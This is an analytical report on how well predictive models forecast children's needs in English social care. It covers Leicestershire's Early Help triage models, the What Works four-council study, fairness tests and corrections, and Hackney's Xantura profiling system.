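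On the test records, the first step alone would have sent 3,115 children to the council's most intensive service, more than twice as many as staff sent. The remaining 1,193 would have gone to a model that flags about three children in four. Much of this group is older children, whom the model flags even more often. Very few children would have ended up with no action. The procedure would therefore have worsened the shortage of places without saving any assessments. It also seems inconsistent with the team's refusal, in the published study, to let AI drive referrals.

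The researchers' more modest proposal was to use the score as a second opinion at triage. Before anyone looked at a score, a typical Leicestershire child had a 33% chance of going to Early Help support. A flag would raise that to 38%, and no flag would lower it to 20%. A worker who has read the form and spoken to the school will usually have learned much more than a flag would add. The score might be more useful if the council showed it only for the one child in ten who scores above 0.5, since these children have about a 50% chance of going to Early Help support. The researchers did not test this, and nobody has measured whether staff tend to overlook these children.

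Leicestershire's results are not unusually poor. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* describes earlier research that also found no evidence that models for children's social care worked well.

The team said in the study that it was pursuing a further collaboration with the council, with plans to analyse primary and secondary pupils separately, add new demographic information and model the needs of whole families. In the May 2024 slides these were still future work, and the team does not appear to have published a follow-up since. Modelling families might help more than the other two changes, because the council offers support to households.

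## Whether other data or methods predict better

Leicestershire's best model reached an AUC of 0.63 using little besides school records. It may have performed poorly because those records left out the referral form and nearly everything about the parents. Children's difficulties and staff's responses to them may also be hard to predict from any records. Researchers elsewhere have tried social workers' case notes, linked health records and thousands of facts about each child. Some of their models did better than Leicestershire's, but they predicted different outcomes.

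### Four councils and eight outcomes

What Works for Children's Social Care, the research centre that commissioned Leslie and colleagues' ethics review, published its own test of predictive models in September 2020. Vicky Clayton, Michael Sanders and three colleagues spent 18 months working on models for four councils, in the North West, South West, West Midlands and South East. The software they used to process text predates today's language models.

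Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict, according to CYP Now. Most concerned whether a case would become more serious. One, for example, was whether a child whose case staff had closed would come back within twelve months and then get a child protection plan or go into care. Only one outcome involved Early Help: whether a family that had successfully finished it would be referred to statutory services within a year. All eight outcomes were future events, whereas the Leicestershire models had to reproduce a decision that staff were making at the time.

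The researchers tested each outcome in four designs to answer two questions, which Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* describes. The first was whether adding text from social workers' reports to structured data, such as ages, dates and categories, improved the models. The second was how well a model performed when it learned only from earlier cases, as it would have to in real use. The Leicestershire team does not seem to have run this second, stricter test.

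Before starting the analysis, the team decided that a model would succeed if its average precision was above 0.65. To calculate average precision, an analyst ranks the cases from highest score to lowest, finds the precision at each child with the outcome (the share of children ranked so far who have it), and averages those figures. For example, if two children in ten have the outcome and the model ranks them first and fifth, the figures are 1/1 and 2/5, so the average precision is 0.70 and the model passes. If it ranks them second and fifth, the average is 0.45 and it fails.

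Random guessing would score roughly the base rate, which was between 2% and 7% for seven of the outcomes and 17% for the other. A score of 0.65 was at least nine times better than guessing for those seven, but the researchers still thought it too low a standard for using a model in practice. Later accounts have described the score loosely. Community Care calls it 65% precision, and the University of Oxford's *Automating analysis*, which summarises a workshop where Sanders spoke, calls it 65% accuracy. The difference from accuracy matters because a model that never flagged anyone would have been at least 93% accurate on those seven outcomes.

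None of the models passed. CYP Now reports that there were 24, although eight outcomes in four designs would make 32, and it does not explain the difference. On average, the models missed four out of five children who had the outcome, and six out of ten flags were wrong.

If 50 of a council's 1,000 cases will escalate, a model with those averages would flag 25 children, ten of them correctly, and miss the other 40. Picking 25 at random would find one or two, so the models did better than chance. The researchers were more worried about the 40 missed children, because a low score might discourage a social worker from looking further into a valid concern.

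Ten of the 24 models had an AUC above 0.65, higher than any in Leicestershire. The researchers called this an "easy win" because the models scored well mostly by recognising the many children who were not at risk. The other 14 scored 0.65 or below, so Leicestershire's 0.63 looks fairly ordinary for English council records.

Adding the text helped some models and harmed others. For just over half of the models, more cases might have improved the predictions, but records from further back were unlikely to. Sanders told Community Care that text is especially likely to go out of date, because councils change their systems and ways of working, and staff leave. Someone who wrote a note seven years earlier may have been trained in a different approach and filled in a different form.

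A council cannot build up a large set of useful records just by waiting, because the oldest records stop being useful as new ones arrive.

### A better result from one council

Sanders, a former chief scientist at the Behavioural Insights Team (originally the government's "nudge unit"), had expected the text to help more because an earlier study in a single borough had found that it did. In *We need to talk about machine learning*, written before the 2020 results, he cited that study as some basis for believing in these methods, but warned that simpler analysis often does just as well.

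*Using Data Science in Policy* (2017) reports a Behavioural Insights Team study of one council, which received about 11,000 children's cases over two years and closed 5,117 of them immediately with no further action. Of the children whose cases were closed, 1,693 later came back, including 583 (11% of those closed) with something serious, such as a child protection enquiry. The team wanted to identify the 583 from what the council knew when it closed their cases.

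Most of the information was in the social workers' notes. The team used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to extract topics from the notes. They gave these topics to a gradient boosting model, along with the child's age, sex, school attendance and exclusions, the source of the referral and the risks the social worker had identified. The model flagged about 6% of the closed cases, including nearly half of those where the child later came back with serious problems. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the cases where the child did not.

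The team gives an exact recall only for a version that used the text alone (45.6%). If the model that used both kinds of data had a similar recall, it made about 266 correct flags and 27 wrong ones among the 5,117 cases, a precision of about 90%, and missed 317 children.

| | What the model predicted | Base rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One council, 2017 | Closed case returns and escalates | 11% | Nearly half | About 90% |
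| Four councils, 2020 | Eight later outcomes, on average | 2–17% | About 20% | About 40% |
| Leicestershire | Staff send the child to Early Help support | 33% | 83% | 38% |

The recall and precision figures in the table depend on where each team set its cut-off, so they do not rank the models exactly. But the 2017 model has both higher recall and higher precision than the 2020 average, and a different cut-off could not produce both. The choice of outcome does not fully explain the difference either, because one of the eight models in 2020 predicted almost the same outcome as the 2017 model, a closed case that returned within a year and escalated, and it also failed.

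One likely reason is that the earlier study covered one council for two years. The council's workers probably wrote their notes in much the same way throughout, so the phrases the model learned kept their meaning. A model fitted to that council's data could be accurate there but useless in a neighbouring area.

The test may also have overstated how well the model predicts, because siblings often have nearly identical case notes. If one child's notes were used to build the model and a sibling's to test it, the model could do well by matching similar notes without having learned much about risk. The Behavioural Insights Team does not say whether it kept siblings together, or whether it tested the model on later cases than those used to build it. It also defines the outcome inconsistently, once as a return within three months that ends in a protection plan or care, and elsewhere as a later return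 with serious activity.

The model's most useful topic from the notes came from passages where the social worker explained at some length why they were closing the case, often because there was too little evidence or the family would not accept help. One social worker the team interviewed described the gut feeling that a case "will come back because we haven't effectively changed the dynamics". So the model was partly detecting doubts that the worker already had. The team suggested that a score might give staff grounds to spend longer on a case they felt uneasy about, but that is different from finding a family nobody was worried about.

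A very good result in one borough counts for less than the failure to repeat it in four other councils. Sanders, who worked on both studies, said he was surprised by how badly the models performed in 2020 and that his views had changed with the evidence. He thought it was now up to anyone claiming that prediction worked to publish their models' accuracy.

Some people in the field read the 2020 results less pessimistically. ADCS pointed out that the researchers had not tried to establish whether such models could ever work, and thought the idea might be worth exploring if it helped councils to support families before a crisis. Gary Davies, who managed Somerset County Council's work on its own models, told the University of Oxford workshop that prediction was better suited to targeting Early Help than to social work, where everyone already knows the risks are high. It is indeed hard to rank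 children who are all in serious difficulty. But serious outcomes are rarer among families at the Early Help stage, which lowers precision, and Leicestershire's models operated at that stage and did no better.

Shafiq, chief executive of Xantura, which supplied Hackney's tool, also replied in *Data sharing, supported by machine learning, can deliver better outcomes for children*. He argued that the key was to use a wider range of data and prepare it better. Xantura sells that service, but his argument can be tested.

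### Linking health, school and care records

The Welsh records come closest to such a test. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (Crowley, Parkin and colleagues, 2025) joined 18 sets of health, education and social care records from a national research databank. It studied 26,820 children who were aged 10 to 17 at some point between 2013 and 2020 and had ever been in contact with social care. The outcome was a mental health problem recorded in the yearly social care census, meaning that a doctor had diagnosed one or the child was receiving or waiting for specialist mental health services. About 20% of the children had this outcome.

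Gradient boosting, the best of five methods, had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression. The confidence intervals overlapped and, as in Leicestershire, the choice of method made little difference. The researchers' summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.78 for gradient boosting, but their detailed results list 0.72 to 0.79 for it and 0.73 to 0.78 for another method that also scored 0.75.

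An AUC of 0.75 is clearly better than 0.63, but it would not have satisfied the What Works researchers. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision, was 0.47, compared with about 0.20 for guessing.

Crowley and colleagues conclude that linking varied records can improve prediction, but they did not fit a model to the social care records alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.75 came from the linking. The five most influential factors were the child's age, being in care, substance misuse, a fixed-term exclusion and a parent's mental health problems. A social worker would often know most of these without a linked database.

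The linked data also had large gaps. Experts had listed 287 risk factors for the project. The databank could measure 110 of them, and only 41 of those had data for at least a fifth of the children. The model therefore lacked most of the factors the experts thought important, even though few English councils could assemble a comparable databank.

For children with a mental health problem, the researchers used only facts recorded before the problem first appeared, which stopped the model from learning from its consequences. For the other children, they used everything up to the last date in the child's social care data. Some of the influence of age may come from this difference in cutoff dates. A council would have to use the same cutoff for every child, because it would score them all on the same day.

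These results are hard to compare with Leicestershire's because the models predicted different outcomes. Whether a child has a diagnosis or a place on a waiting list depends largely on health professionals, while the Leicestershire label recorded how the council's own staff allocated its services. Doctors may apply more consistent criteria than council staff. All the Welsh children were also already known to social care, so the model could use facts such as being in care, which would rarely apply to children at an Early Help front door.

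The Welsh label misses children whose problems no service has identified, as the researchers acknowledge. Children in care see more professionals than most children do, so they are more likely to get a diagnosis, and the model may partly predict which children services notice. So the study shows that a model can reach 0.75 on one question about children in difficulty, but it doesn't show that linked records would raise Leicestershire's 0.63.

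The fairness results were poor. In the test on a fifth of the data, the gradient boosting model found none of the Black children who had a mental health problem. The whole study included only 45 such children, so the test would have included about nine. The model missed most children with a problem in every ethnic group. If it normally found one in four, it would miss all nine by chance about one time in 13. The result is a serious warning, but weak evidence of how much the model's performance differs between ethnic groups.

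Part of the problem was the cut-off. The researchers had adjusted the logistic regression to give more weight to children with a problem, but their software did not allow this for gradient boosting. The logistic regression was more even, correctly identifying similar shares of children with and without a problem. Both models were still worse at finding problems in girls and in Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity children. Sanders reported at the Oxford workshop that none of the What Works models showed systematic bias beyond any already in the data. That is some reassurance, but the models miss four children in five, so they find too few in any small group to show anything but a large difference.

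The Welsh team used anonymised records, so it did not need the children's consent. To offer help, a council would have to know whose score it was looking at, which raises the legal questions about linking records that an anonymous study can avoid.

### What 160 teams could not predict

More information about each child does not necessarily make predictions accurate. The Fragile Families study followed the children of about 4,000 American families from birth and gathered almost 13,000 pieces of information on each child. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers used this information to predict six life outcomes, with whatever methods they liked. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that even the best predictions "were not very accurate" and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

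The Challenge is good evidence that a council should not expect much from collecting more facts about each child, but it is weaker evidence about adding more children. It covered fairly few children and had more than three times as many variables as children. With data like that, a program can find many patterns that are there only by chance and do not hold for new children. The What Works researchers thought more cases might improve just over half of their models. Rights for Children therefore goes too far when it treats the Challenge as proof that no amount of data will help.

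Teams in the Challenge also predicted how children's lives turned out, whereas a triage model predicts what a member of staff will decide this week after reading a form. The staff decision should be easier to predict if the model has the information the worker uses. But a research project that follows families from birth should have fuller and more consistent records than a council does. Since 160 teams with such records barely improved on a simple model, a supplier who promises accurate predictions of a child's future from attendance and rent arrears needs to provide figures showing how accurate those predictions are.

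The What Works researchers cited the Challenge alongside their own results and concluded that it was "very challenging" to predict outcomes well in children's social care. The Challenge was not about social care, so it supports that conclusion only indirectly. But sophisticated methods and rich data produced disappointing predictions in both projects, which used data from different countries.

Rights for Children wrongly attributes two error rates to the Challenge. Its site says that the best model missed four out of five at-risk children and wrongly flagged three out of five who did not need help. Those numbers match the averages from the What Works study, but the site misreads the second, which means that three out of five flags were wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model would wrongly flag 15 of the 950 children who did not escalate, or fewer than 2%.

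### Case notes and language models

The most obvious omission from Leicestershire's data was text. Older studies differ on how much it improves prediction. *Using text mining and machine learning for detection of child abuse* (2016) combined Dutch paediatricians' notes with structured health records to detect presumed abuse, and the combination had a higher AUC than either source alone. The Behavioural Insights Team got nearly the same result from text alone as from text and structured data together, which suggests that most of the model's performance came from the notes. In the What Works study, text made no reliable difference.

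*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024), the most recent of these text studies, gives some reasons for the inconsistency. It compared models built from caseworkers' notes with models built from formal risk assessments. The models built from notes did better at recognising cases without the outcome, but they still got fewer than half of those right, and the paper advised caution about using such models for prediction. It also found that caseworkers recorded the same kind of event very differently. After driving a child to see a parent, one would write about the child's emotions and another about the travel arrangements. Some left out important details because a criminal investigation was under way and privacy law applied.

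These studies used topic models or similar methods, which mostly work from the words that appear in a note and lose much of the information about how those words fit together. For example, a note that a mother "did not refuse support" and one that she "did refuse support, not for the first time" share many words but have opposite meanings. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, handle such differences far better. They could also read a school's referral form without anyone first turning it into columns. A language model might therefore succeed with the same files where the methods used in 2020 failed.

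Carey and Singh describe social workers in the UK already using generative AI in core tasks, including the assessment of complex needs. A language model that summarises a family's history can influence a triage decision without producing a score, because its summary determines which events the worker reads about first. Its errors are harder to count than those of a model with published recall and precision.

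If a caseworker left out the most important fact, a language model could not recover it, however well it read the notes. If the notes contain the worker's reasons for a decision, a model can predict that decision almost perfectly but still be useless for triage, because the worker would already have decided. A fair test on Early Help would give the model only the school's form and the information the council held on the day the form arrived.

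Such a test would also have to allow for disagreement among staff. Suppose ten workers read the form about Sam, and seven would offer the family intensive support while three would suggest a young carers' group. The best possible model would predict intensive support and would still be wrong 30% of the time, because the decision would depend on which worker was on duty.

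## Which children the records leave out and whose needs the models miss

Councils want to know which families need help, but no database records this directly, so developers train their models on a recorded substitute, such as triage decisions. A model that matched every triage decision in Leicestershire would predict only what staff do with the families who reach them. Using a substitute disadvantages some children more than others.

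### What goes into the label besides need

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish the outcome that decision-makers care about, which nobody can observe directly, from the "proxy" that a model predicts instead. They cite, for example, an American model that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model understated how much care Black patients needed.

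In Leicestershire, the triage decision is the proxy for need. That decision also depends on the scale of need staff were using at the time, whether a service had room, and whether the family agreed.

The records cover more than three years, including the pandemic. If triage staff became stricter or more generous during that time, two children in identical circumstances could have different labels depending on when they were assessed, and the model would learn a standard somewhere in between. The researchers could not have seen this in their results without comparing the years, because a shift in the council's standards would otherwise look like random noise.

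A shortage of services affects the label more directly. *The turning point for early help* (Hampson) reports a survey of more than 250 Action for Children practitioners, 62% of whom said there was too little early help for families. One family support worker said staff could direct people elsewhere but there were "long waiting lists for everything". In Leicestershire's data, directing a family to an outside organisation counts as "some action". So if staff want to give a family a support worker but none is free, and they pass on a local charity's number instead, the family is labelled as having lesser need.

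Staff sent 331 of every 1,000 referred children to a support worker. Suppose the service had room for only those 331, but 450 children needed a support worker (an invented figure). A model that recognised need perfectly would flag all 450, and the test would count 119 of the flags as wrong because staff had not sent those children. The model's precision would be 74%, and an analyst who tried to raise it would be fitting the model to the shortage of places.

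The services a council offers can also affect which children the model flags. Leicestershire County Council offers youth work, usually as 12 one-to-one sessions, and runs groups for children aged eight and over who take risks or have lived with domestic abuse. The researchers do not list which of these they counted as Early Help support. If they did not count youth groups, and staff tend to send a struggling thirteen-year-old to a group but give a struggling six-year-old's parents a support worker, the model will treat being young as a sign of greater need. That could partly explain why the children it correctly flagged for support had a median age of 8, while those it correctly left out had a median age of 14.

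The records can miss a family's refusal at two points. The council accepts a referral only with the family's consent and engagement, so parents who say no when the school asks never enter the data. Parents who say no later may be recorded as "no action". That group has about 1,480 children in it, and probably mixes families who needed no help, families who declined it and families for whom the council had nothing to offer. This mix may have contributed to the very weak results of the model used to predict "no action". If parents who have had bad experiences with social workers refuse more often, a model will also associate their circumstances with low need.

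A council could avoid all this by training the model on what happened to the child later, such as whether the family came to need a social worker, but help changes that outcome. Suppose 40 of every 100 families like Dawn's would reach a social worker without help, and only 20 with it. If the council helps all of them, the records show a risk of 20%. A model would rank these families below an unsupported group whose risk is 30%, and a council that followed the ranking would move its support workers away from families who were benefiting from them.

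*The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) discusses a version of this problem in American child welfare, for a tool that estimates whether a child in care could safely go home. Nobody can know how a child who stayed in care would have done at home, so the developers used only the records of children who did go back, and predicted whether they returned to care. The Early Help equivalent would be training only on families who got no support. Those are mostly the families staff thought needed it least, so the model would have few examples of the children it was meant to find.

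### When flags become training data

Once staff can see a model's flags, the flags influence their decisions, which the council will then use to train the next version. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) describes the best-known example of such a loop. Police are sent to a neighbourhood on the basis of a model's predictions, they record more crime because they are there, and the new records lead to police being sent back, whatever the real crime rate.

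*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) divides these loops into five types by what the decision changes: who is in the data, the person's real circumstances, the recorded facts about them, the recorded outcome, or the model. Triage could produce all five. Schools that notice the council acting on absences may refer more absent pupils. Support may change a child's circumstances. Leicestershire's data include a count of triage decisions for each child, so a flag that brought Sam back to triage would raise a number used to calculate his next score. And if a worker sends Sam to support because of the flag, the prediction will be recorded as correct.

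The size of that last effect can be estimated from the Leicestershire test. The Early Help support model flagged 1,931 children whom staff had not sent to support, and did not flag 242 whom they had. Suppose staff had seen the flags and followed the model in one in ten of these cases. They would have sent 193 more children to support and 24 fewer. Measured against these new decisions, recall would rise from 83% to 86% and precision from 38% to 44%. A manager reviewing the tool after a year would see an improvement, although neither the model nor any child's needs had changed. If the service had no extra places, the net 169 additional children would also have displaced others.

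Refitting the model to staff decisions that its flags had influenced would strengthen its existing patterns. For example, if it flags younger children more readily, staff will send more of them to support, and the next version will give more weight to being young.

Pagan found that feedback loops can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it. For example, a triage worker might be put off by how a parent sounds on the phone, which school records don't contain. Flags based only on those records could bring decisions about such families closer to the average, which would make the next set of records a little fairer.

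A council can limit the problem by hiding the score on a random share of forms and refitting the model only to those. A council with 5,000 referrals a year that hid the score on one in five would gain 1,000 usable records a year, so it would need a decade to collect as many as the Leicestershire team used for training. Asking staff to record a decision before the score appears would be faster, if they did not skip through that step.

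### The children nobody referred

Everyone in the Leicestershire data had already come to the council's attention. Lima Neto and colleagues counted 23,420 children as never referred, but the county has well over 100,000 children, so these are only some of those without a referral. The researchers do not explain which ones they counted.

No one knows how many of the 23,420 needed help. As an illustration, suppose that 5% did and that the Early Help support model would find 83% of them, its recall for referred children. Suppose it would also wrongly flag 67% of the rest, as it did in the test.

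| | Needs help | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 972 | 14,907 | 15,879 |
| Model does not flag | 199 | 7,342 | 7,541 |
| Total | 1,171 | 22,249 | 23,420 |

About 970 of the model's flags would be right and 14,900 wrong. If each flag took an hour to look into, the work would occupy about ten people for a year, and they would contact 15 families who didn't need help for every one who did. Picking the same number of children at random would find 794 of the 1,171, so the model would find about 180 more. At the stricter cut-off that the researchers marked as optimal, about 620 flags would be right and 7,570 wrong, or one right flag in 13.

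Either rate could be different in this group. There might be fewer wrong flags, because pupils whom no one has referred presumably have better attendance and fewer exclusions. But recall would probably fall too, because teachers tend to refer children whose difficulties show, as Sam's absences do. The children left over are more likely to be those who come to school every day, behave well and look after a parent at night, and their school records would look ordinary. The count of triage decisions is also an obstacle. It averaged 1.6 in the training data, where every child had presumably had at least one, so a child whom nobody had referred would have a count of zero, a value the model was not trained on.

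Other children have hardly any records. They include toddlers, pupils who have just moved from another county and, probably, many pupils at private schools. The Department for Education warns that when poorer families are over-represented in the data, a tool misses children at risk in more affluent ones. Searching council records for unnoticed children would therefore work least well for those the council knows least about, although finding them is the main reason to search.

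A council could estimate how many children it was missing by asking a random sample of families who had never had a referral to agree to an assessment. If 400 took part and 20 turned out to need help, the true share would probably be between 3% and 7%. The estimate of the model's recall would be much less precise, because it would be based on only those 20 children. Families who refused would be missing from this sample too.

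### Younger children and teenagers

The Leicestershire team did more than most researchers in this field by publishing errors for separate groups. They compared false negative rates, and the largest gaps were in the model for "some action":

| Group | Children who got "some action" | Share the model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7.5 years | 872 | 38% |
| 7.5 to 12.5 | 720 | 21% |
| Over 12.5 | 851 | 3% |
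| Attendance of half or less, four years earlier | 873 | 36% |
| Attendance above half, four years earlier | 1,570 | 12% |

The youngest group made up just over a third of these children but nearly two-thirds of those the model missed. (In their discussion, the researchers give the 3% to the middle age group by mistake.)

The age and attendance biases that Lima Neto and colleagues treat as separate are probably the same bias. The low-attendance group is 36% of the children in the table, which matches the share of all children whose blank attendance records for that year probably became zeros. It is also almost exactly the same size as the group aged under 7.5, who were too young for school four years before. So the low-attendance group most likely consists of children with no record, nearly all of them young, and the 36% is not evidence of whether the model misses truants. Sam, who went to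 school normally at nine and stopped at thirteen, would be in the other group.

The likely cause is that young children's records contain so little, though this is an inference. Leah, who is six, would have real values for at most two or three of the seven periods that most facts cover. When the columns barely distinguish one child from another, a model can do little more than give each child a score close to the average for their age. If teenagers usually get "some action", the model will score nearly all of them above 0.5 and flag them. If the youngest children get it about half the time, many of them will score just below 0.5 and the model will miss them.

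That would mean the 3% for teenagers doesn't come from any skill at recognising which of them need help. The model probably also flagged most of the teenagers who did not get "some action". The study does not report wrong flags by age, so nobody can check this without the data.

Being missed by the "some action" model is less worrying for young children, because the alternatives were no help or more intensive help. The Early Help support model leans towards younger children, so it may well have flagged some of those the "some action" model missed. The greater concern is teenagers missed by the Early Help support model, which is used to decide who might get a family support worker. The researchers tested that model for differences by sex and area deprivation but not by age, even though the median ages of 8 and 14 suggest that it misses many older children.

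In the "no action" model, the false negative rates were 36% for the youngest group, 56% for the middle group and 23% for the oldest. A false negative in this model is a child who needed no help but whom the model failed to clear, which wastes some staff time. The dangerous error is clearing a child who needed help, and the researchers did not compare how often that happened in each group. The low false negative rate for teenagers suggests that the model would clear them more readily than other children, including some who needed help.

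### Two attempts to even out the errors

Lima Neto and colleagues tried two standard corrections, both aimed at making the false negative rates more equal.

The threshold optimiser leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. It calculates each age group's false negative rate at every possible cut-off and picks a combination of cut-offs that makes the rates equal. For the "some action" model, this might mean flagging a six-year-old at a score of 0.4 but a fourteen-year-old only at 0.7. Many combinations would make the rates equal, some of them at a high level, and the optimiser chooses between them using another measure, such as overall accuracy.

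In Leicestershire the adjustment narrowed the gap between the age groups, but the researchers report that the false negative rate rose by more than 0.30 in every group. Taken literally, this means the model went from missing 38% of the youngest children to missing more than 68%. Every group would have been better off with the unequal version.

The exponentiated gradient method changes the model by refitting it many times. After each fit, the program checks which groups have too many missed children and increases the penalty for missing a child in those groups. The final rule is usually a mixture of these versions, and the program picks one at random for each prediction. A child near the cut-off could therefore be flagged one day and not the next on the same record, and the council would have to explain this to a parent.

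This method worked better for "some action". The overall false negative rate fell from 21% to 15%, most groups improved, and the differences between groups were the smallest of any version. On the test records, the corrected model would have found about 140 more of the children who got "some action", but it would also have wrongly flagged about 200 more of those who did not, raising the share of them it flagged from about 66% to 77%.

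The correction moved the model towards flagging everybody. A model that flags everybody misses no one in any group, so it would pass a test of equal false negative rates despite being useless. A council that set such a test would also need to limit wrong flags in each group.

| Model | Groups the team tried to even out | Separate cut-offs | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Help support | Sex, area deprivation | Smaller gaps, more children missed overall | Smaller gaps, more children missed overall |
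| Some action | Age, attendance | Smaller gaps, far more missed in every group | Smallest gaps, fewer missed, more wrong flags |
| No action | Age | Smaller gaps, higher rate in every group | Smaller gaps, higher rate in every group |

The researchers write in their discussion that the corrections improved the models for both Early Help support and "some action". Their results support this only for retraining the "some action" model. For Early Help support, both correction methods made the model miss more children in order to close gaps, most of which the researchers had judged not to be significant.

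Neither method adds information about a six-year-old. If sparse records are the cause, the remedies would be a separate model for young children or data from nurseries and health visitors, though that data would bring in more sensitive records.

A council also has to decide which error rate to make equal across groups, since it usually cannot equalise all of them. Suppose 20% of children in one group and 40% in another go on to receive support, and in both groups the model finds 80% of those children and wrongly flags half of the others. These error rates are equal, but only 29% of flags are right in the first group, compared with 52% in the second, so families in the first group get far more pointless phone calls for each useful one. The Department for Education calls fairness "highly subjective" and tells councils to settle on a definition before they build anything.

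### Girls, boys and a test that found no difference

The Early Help support model missed 19.1% of the girls whom staff had sent to support and 15.5% of the boys. Using a two-sample z-test, the researchers estimated that a gap at least this large would occur by chance 8% of the time if the true rates were the same. This was above the 5% limit they had set, so they concluded that the model was not biased by sex.

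The test cannot show that girls and boys are missed at equal rates. A result above the limit means the data are compatible with equal rates, but they may also be compatible with quite unequal ones. With 577 girls and 846 boys, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly eight percentage points. Girls were missed more often in this sample, and if the true gap were the same size, a test with this many children would detect it only about four times in ten. Detecting it reliably would take roughly two and a half times as many children.

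The model missed about 110 girls. At the boys' rate, it would have missed about 89. The difference of 21 may be due to chance, but a council that had to choose would be wiser to treat the gap as possibly real than to assume there is none. The council would do better to decide beforehand on the largest gap it would accept, say five percentage points, and check whether the data rule out a larger one. These data do not rule out a gap above five points.

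Error rates for small groups can show little. For children whose sex is categorised as "other", the study gives a false negative rate of 33% in one model and 8% in another, but the group sizes imply that these are one child out of three and one out of 13.

### Ethnicity in two categories

The data recorded ethnicity in seven categories, including "not stated" and "missing". The researchers merged them into white and not white because the smaller groups had few children. They then compared the share of children each model classified correctly. The Early Help support model classified 48.7% of white children correctly and 51.5% of the rest. For each of the other two models, the two groups' shares were within a percentage point of each other. The team concluded that the models performed similarly across ethnic groups.

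The study defines its "not white" group as everyone outside the white category. If this definition was applied literally, the group had 945 children in the test set, of whom 540 had no ethnicity on record and only 405 were known to be Asian, Black, mixed or from another ethnic group. The 540, more than half the group, could include any number of white children, which would bring the figures for the two groups closer together.

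Merging the groups also hides differences between them. There were 58 Black children in the test set. If staff sent a third of them, about 19, to support, the model would miss three at its usual rate. If it missed ten instead, accuracy for the "not white" group would fall by only 0.7 of a percentage point. Too many flags for one group and too few for another could cancel out entirely.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure here because it counts a missed child and a wrong flag equally. The researchers published false negative rates by sex, age, attendance and area, but not by ethnicity, and none for disabled children or those with special educational needs, whom equality law also protects. They dropped first language from the data because 29% of the values were missing, so they could not check how the models performed for children whose parents speak little English. Those parents may find it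 hardest to ask for help.

With so few children, separate rates for each ethnic group would have been very uncertain. Publishing them with their uncertainty ranges would still have been more useful than omitting them, because readers could have seen that the data were too limited to support a conclusion.

### Poverty and the area index

Lima Neto and colleagues sorted the Leicestershire children into five classes by the share of children around their home who live in income-deprived families, and concluded that the models showed no bias by area deprivation. This seems at first to contradict the critics' argument that models built on public records treat poverty as a sign of danger.

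| Class, from least to most deprived | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the Early Help support model | 19% | 22% | 13% | 17% | 16% |
| Missed by the "some action" model | 22% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 18% |

The study describes the classes as bands, with class 5 covering areas where more than 80% of children live in income-deprived families. That cannot be right, because the five classes are nearly equal in size and the average share was 13%. The classes are more likely to be fifths of the children, ranked by deprivation. The table is ordered on the assumption that class 5 is still the most deprived, as the study describes.

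Three of the 30 comparisons between classes across the three models were statistically significant, and all three involved class 2, where the models missed the most children. One or two significant results in 30 could easily be chance, but two of the models both missed slightly more children in better-off areas. So there is no sign that the models overlook children in poor areas. If anything, they overlook children elsewhere, which the Department for Education also warned about.

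Critics such as Keddell and Stanley worry mainly about the opposite error, in which a model flags poor families who don't need attention. The researchers did not compare wrong flags between areas, so their finding does not test this concern. When the same cut-off applies to everybody, a model that misses fewer children in poor areas usually does so because it gives higher scores there, so it also tends to flag more children there who don't need help. The small differences suggest that this effect was modest in Leicestershire.

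The finding may not carry over to other tools, either. The Leicestershire models had no benefits, housing or police records, which critics object to most. The index also describes a neighbourhood, so a family on benefits in a prosperous village counts as well off. Free school meals, which the models used, would have been a better measure of a family's own poverty, but the team did not publish separate error rates for children who did and did not receive them.

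A model can also have equal error rates across groups when the staff whose decisions form the label treat those groups unequally. Suppose 100 children on a poor estate and 100 in comfortable villages have the same difficulties, but staff send 40 from the estate to support and 20 from the villages, because they expect to find trouble on the estate or because the village parents sound as if they are coping. A model that finds 80% of the recorded cases in each place will correctly flag 32 children on the estate and 16 in the villages. Its false negative rate is 20% in both, so it passes the fairness test, but that rate leaves out the 20 other village children whom staff would have sent to support at the estate's rate.

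## What happened when English councils tried predictive tools

The Leicestershire and What Works models were research projects that scored old records. A few English councils have sent scores or alerts about named children to the staff who work with families. Hackney, Bristol, and Barking and Dagenham are the best documented. None of the three built a tool only for Early Help triage, so their experience is indirect evidence about that use and better evidence of how councils test and abandon such tools.

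Hackney's and Bristol's tools grew out of the Troubled Families programme. From 2012 the government paid councils by results for finding families with several problems and improving their situation. Councils had to match records from different services to find those families, which made it easy to move on to prediction. Lisa Holmes, who co-led the ethics review for What Works, told Community Care in 2019 that there had been "mission creep". The programme, later renamed Supporting Families, ended in March 2025, according to the Department for Education's *Supporting Families Whole Family Working Informing Future System Reform*.

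### Hackney

Hackney council paid Xantura from 2015 to develop the Early Help Profiling System. Liddicott, the head of service who defended it, wanted to use it to find which of Hackney's 54,000 children would benefit most from Early Help, but London Councils, the umbrella body that backed the project, described it in its *Venture Spotlight* as a way to identify children "most at risk of neglect or abuse". A model that predicts abuse may be poor at predicting a need for Early Help.

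*Data scores as governance*, a 2018 study by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, describes how the system worked, based on information requests and interviews. The system combined records of school attendance, exclusions, rent arrears, debt, domestic violence, antisocial behaviour, substance misuse and social care. A developer told the researchers that only certain events triggered the model. A half-day exclusion would not be enough, but a series of increasingly serious exclusions ending with the child punching a teacher, combined with recent offending, would. If the score passed a threshold, the council could identify the family, and a professional already working with them would get an alert. Xantura was also developing software to write a short report on each family, so that staff would read reasons for concern instead of a number.

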